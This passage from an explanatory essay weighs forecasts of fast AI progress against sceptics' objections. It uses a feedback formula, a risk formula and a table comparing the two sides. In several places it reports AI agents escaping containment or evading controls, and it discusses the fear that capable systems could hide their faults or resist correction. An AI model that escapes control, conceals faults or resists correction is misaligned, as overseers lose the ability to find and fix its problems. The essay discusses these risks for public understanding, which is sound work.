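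The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that better AI software will set off runaway progress within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Their main disagreement is about the strength of a feedback. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, but the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed in the meantime. Suppose the first round of automation adds a year's worth of progress and each later round adds r times as much as the one before:

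total extra progress = 1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r) years, if r is below 1

Suppose the first round adds one year of progress and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is 0.5, the process adds two years in total and fades out. If r is 0.9, it adds ten years, and if r is 1 or more, it continues until something else stops it. A small error in estimating r could therefore mean mistaking a modest boost for runaway growth, and nobody has measured the real equivalent of r well. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence. The METR report shows that the first rounds are happening, but not how quickly the later ones will shrink.

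### What faster progress shows about danger

One sceptical argument, that the danger can be dismissed because superintelligence is a distant fantasy, no longer works after the events of 2026. Landau-Taylor's main complaint was about the leap from "possible" to "soon", but measurements now support "soon" for AI's abilities, as do feats that sceptics once named as tests.

The rest of the disagreement survives, as a simple formula shows:

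risk by 2030 = chance of superintelligence by 2030 × chance of disaster if it arrives

Suppose the news leads everyone to raise the first factor from 20 to 60 percent. Someone who puts the second factor at 50 percent now estimates the total risk at 30 percent instead of 10. Someone who puts it at 0.1 percent now estimates 0.06 percent instead of 0.02. Both estimates triple, so the first is still 500 times the second.

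Speed could raise the second factor as well, by leaving less time to learn how to control such systems. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align (match to human intentions) the goals of an AI that can replace their best researchers. That may be true, but it needs evidence other than a faster pace of research. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also gives separate figures, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He sees a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown, and a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

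Evidence about the second factor has to come from how AI systems behave. Agents that break out of containment are more relevant than any theorem, because escaping control is an early step in the mechanism that people fear. But most current AIs seem fairly nice, and Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how much we can infer from this about far more powerful ones. An agent that escapes a test environment is also still far from being able to defeat every human attempt to stop it. That is the last step in the mechanism, and Baldwin's forecast also failed at its last step.

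### How each side would score the argument

The table applies four of the features that mattered in earlier cases. The entries are the most reasonable versions of each side's view.

| | People who fear AI | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of capability | Good: trends in computation, test scores and the speed of research | Fair: tests say little about real work, and key estimates are wide |
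| Measurement of harm | Partial: agents have already evaded controls | Poor: no past cases and no tested theory |
| Horizon | One to four years for capability, so mistakes will soon show | Short for capability, but the harm often has no date |
| Feedbacks | AI speeds up AI research | Limited chips and data slow it down, and companies fix unruly products |
| Incentives | Companies profit by playing down the danger | Alarm brings attention, donations and status |

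Both sides can be right about measurement because they are mostly scoring different forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that people can usefully forecast milestones in AI's abilities. They agreed with a 96 percent Metaculus forecast of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which they thought was weak evidence about work or danger.

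The feedback loops that the two sides cite also affect different things. Faster AI research brings powerful AI sooner, whereas companies make it less dangerous when they fix faults in their products. These fixes help only if people notice the fault in time and can still correct it. People can usually do both with today's systems. AI risk proponents expect a sufficiently capable system to hide its faults or resist correction, and the rest of their case probably depends on this assumption more than on any other.

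Looking at forecasters' incentives does little to settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of extinction run high because people who believe in AI's power are more likely to work on it, and people who fear it are more likely to take up forecasting it. The smoke experiment suggests the opposite bias, since people hate to look foolish by raising an alarm alone. Both biases probably exist, and nobody has measured which is stronger.
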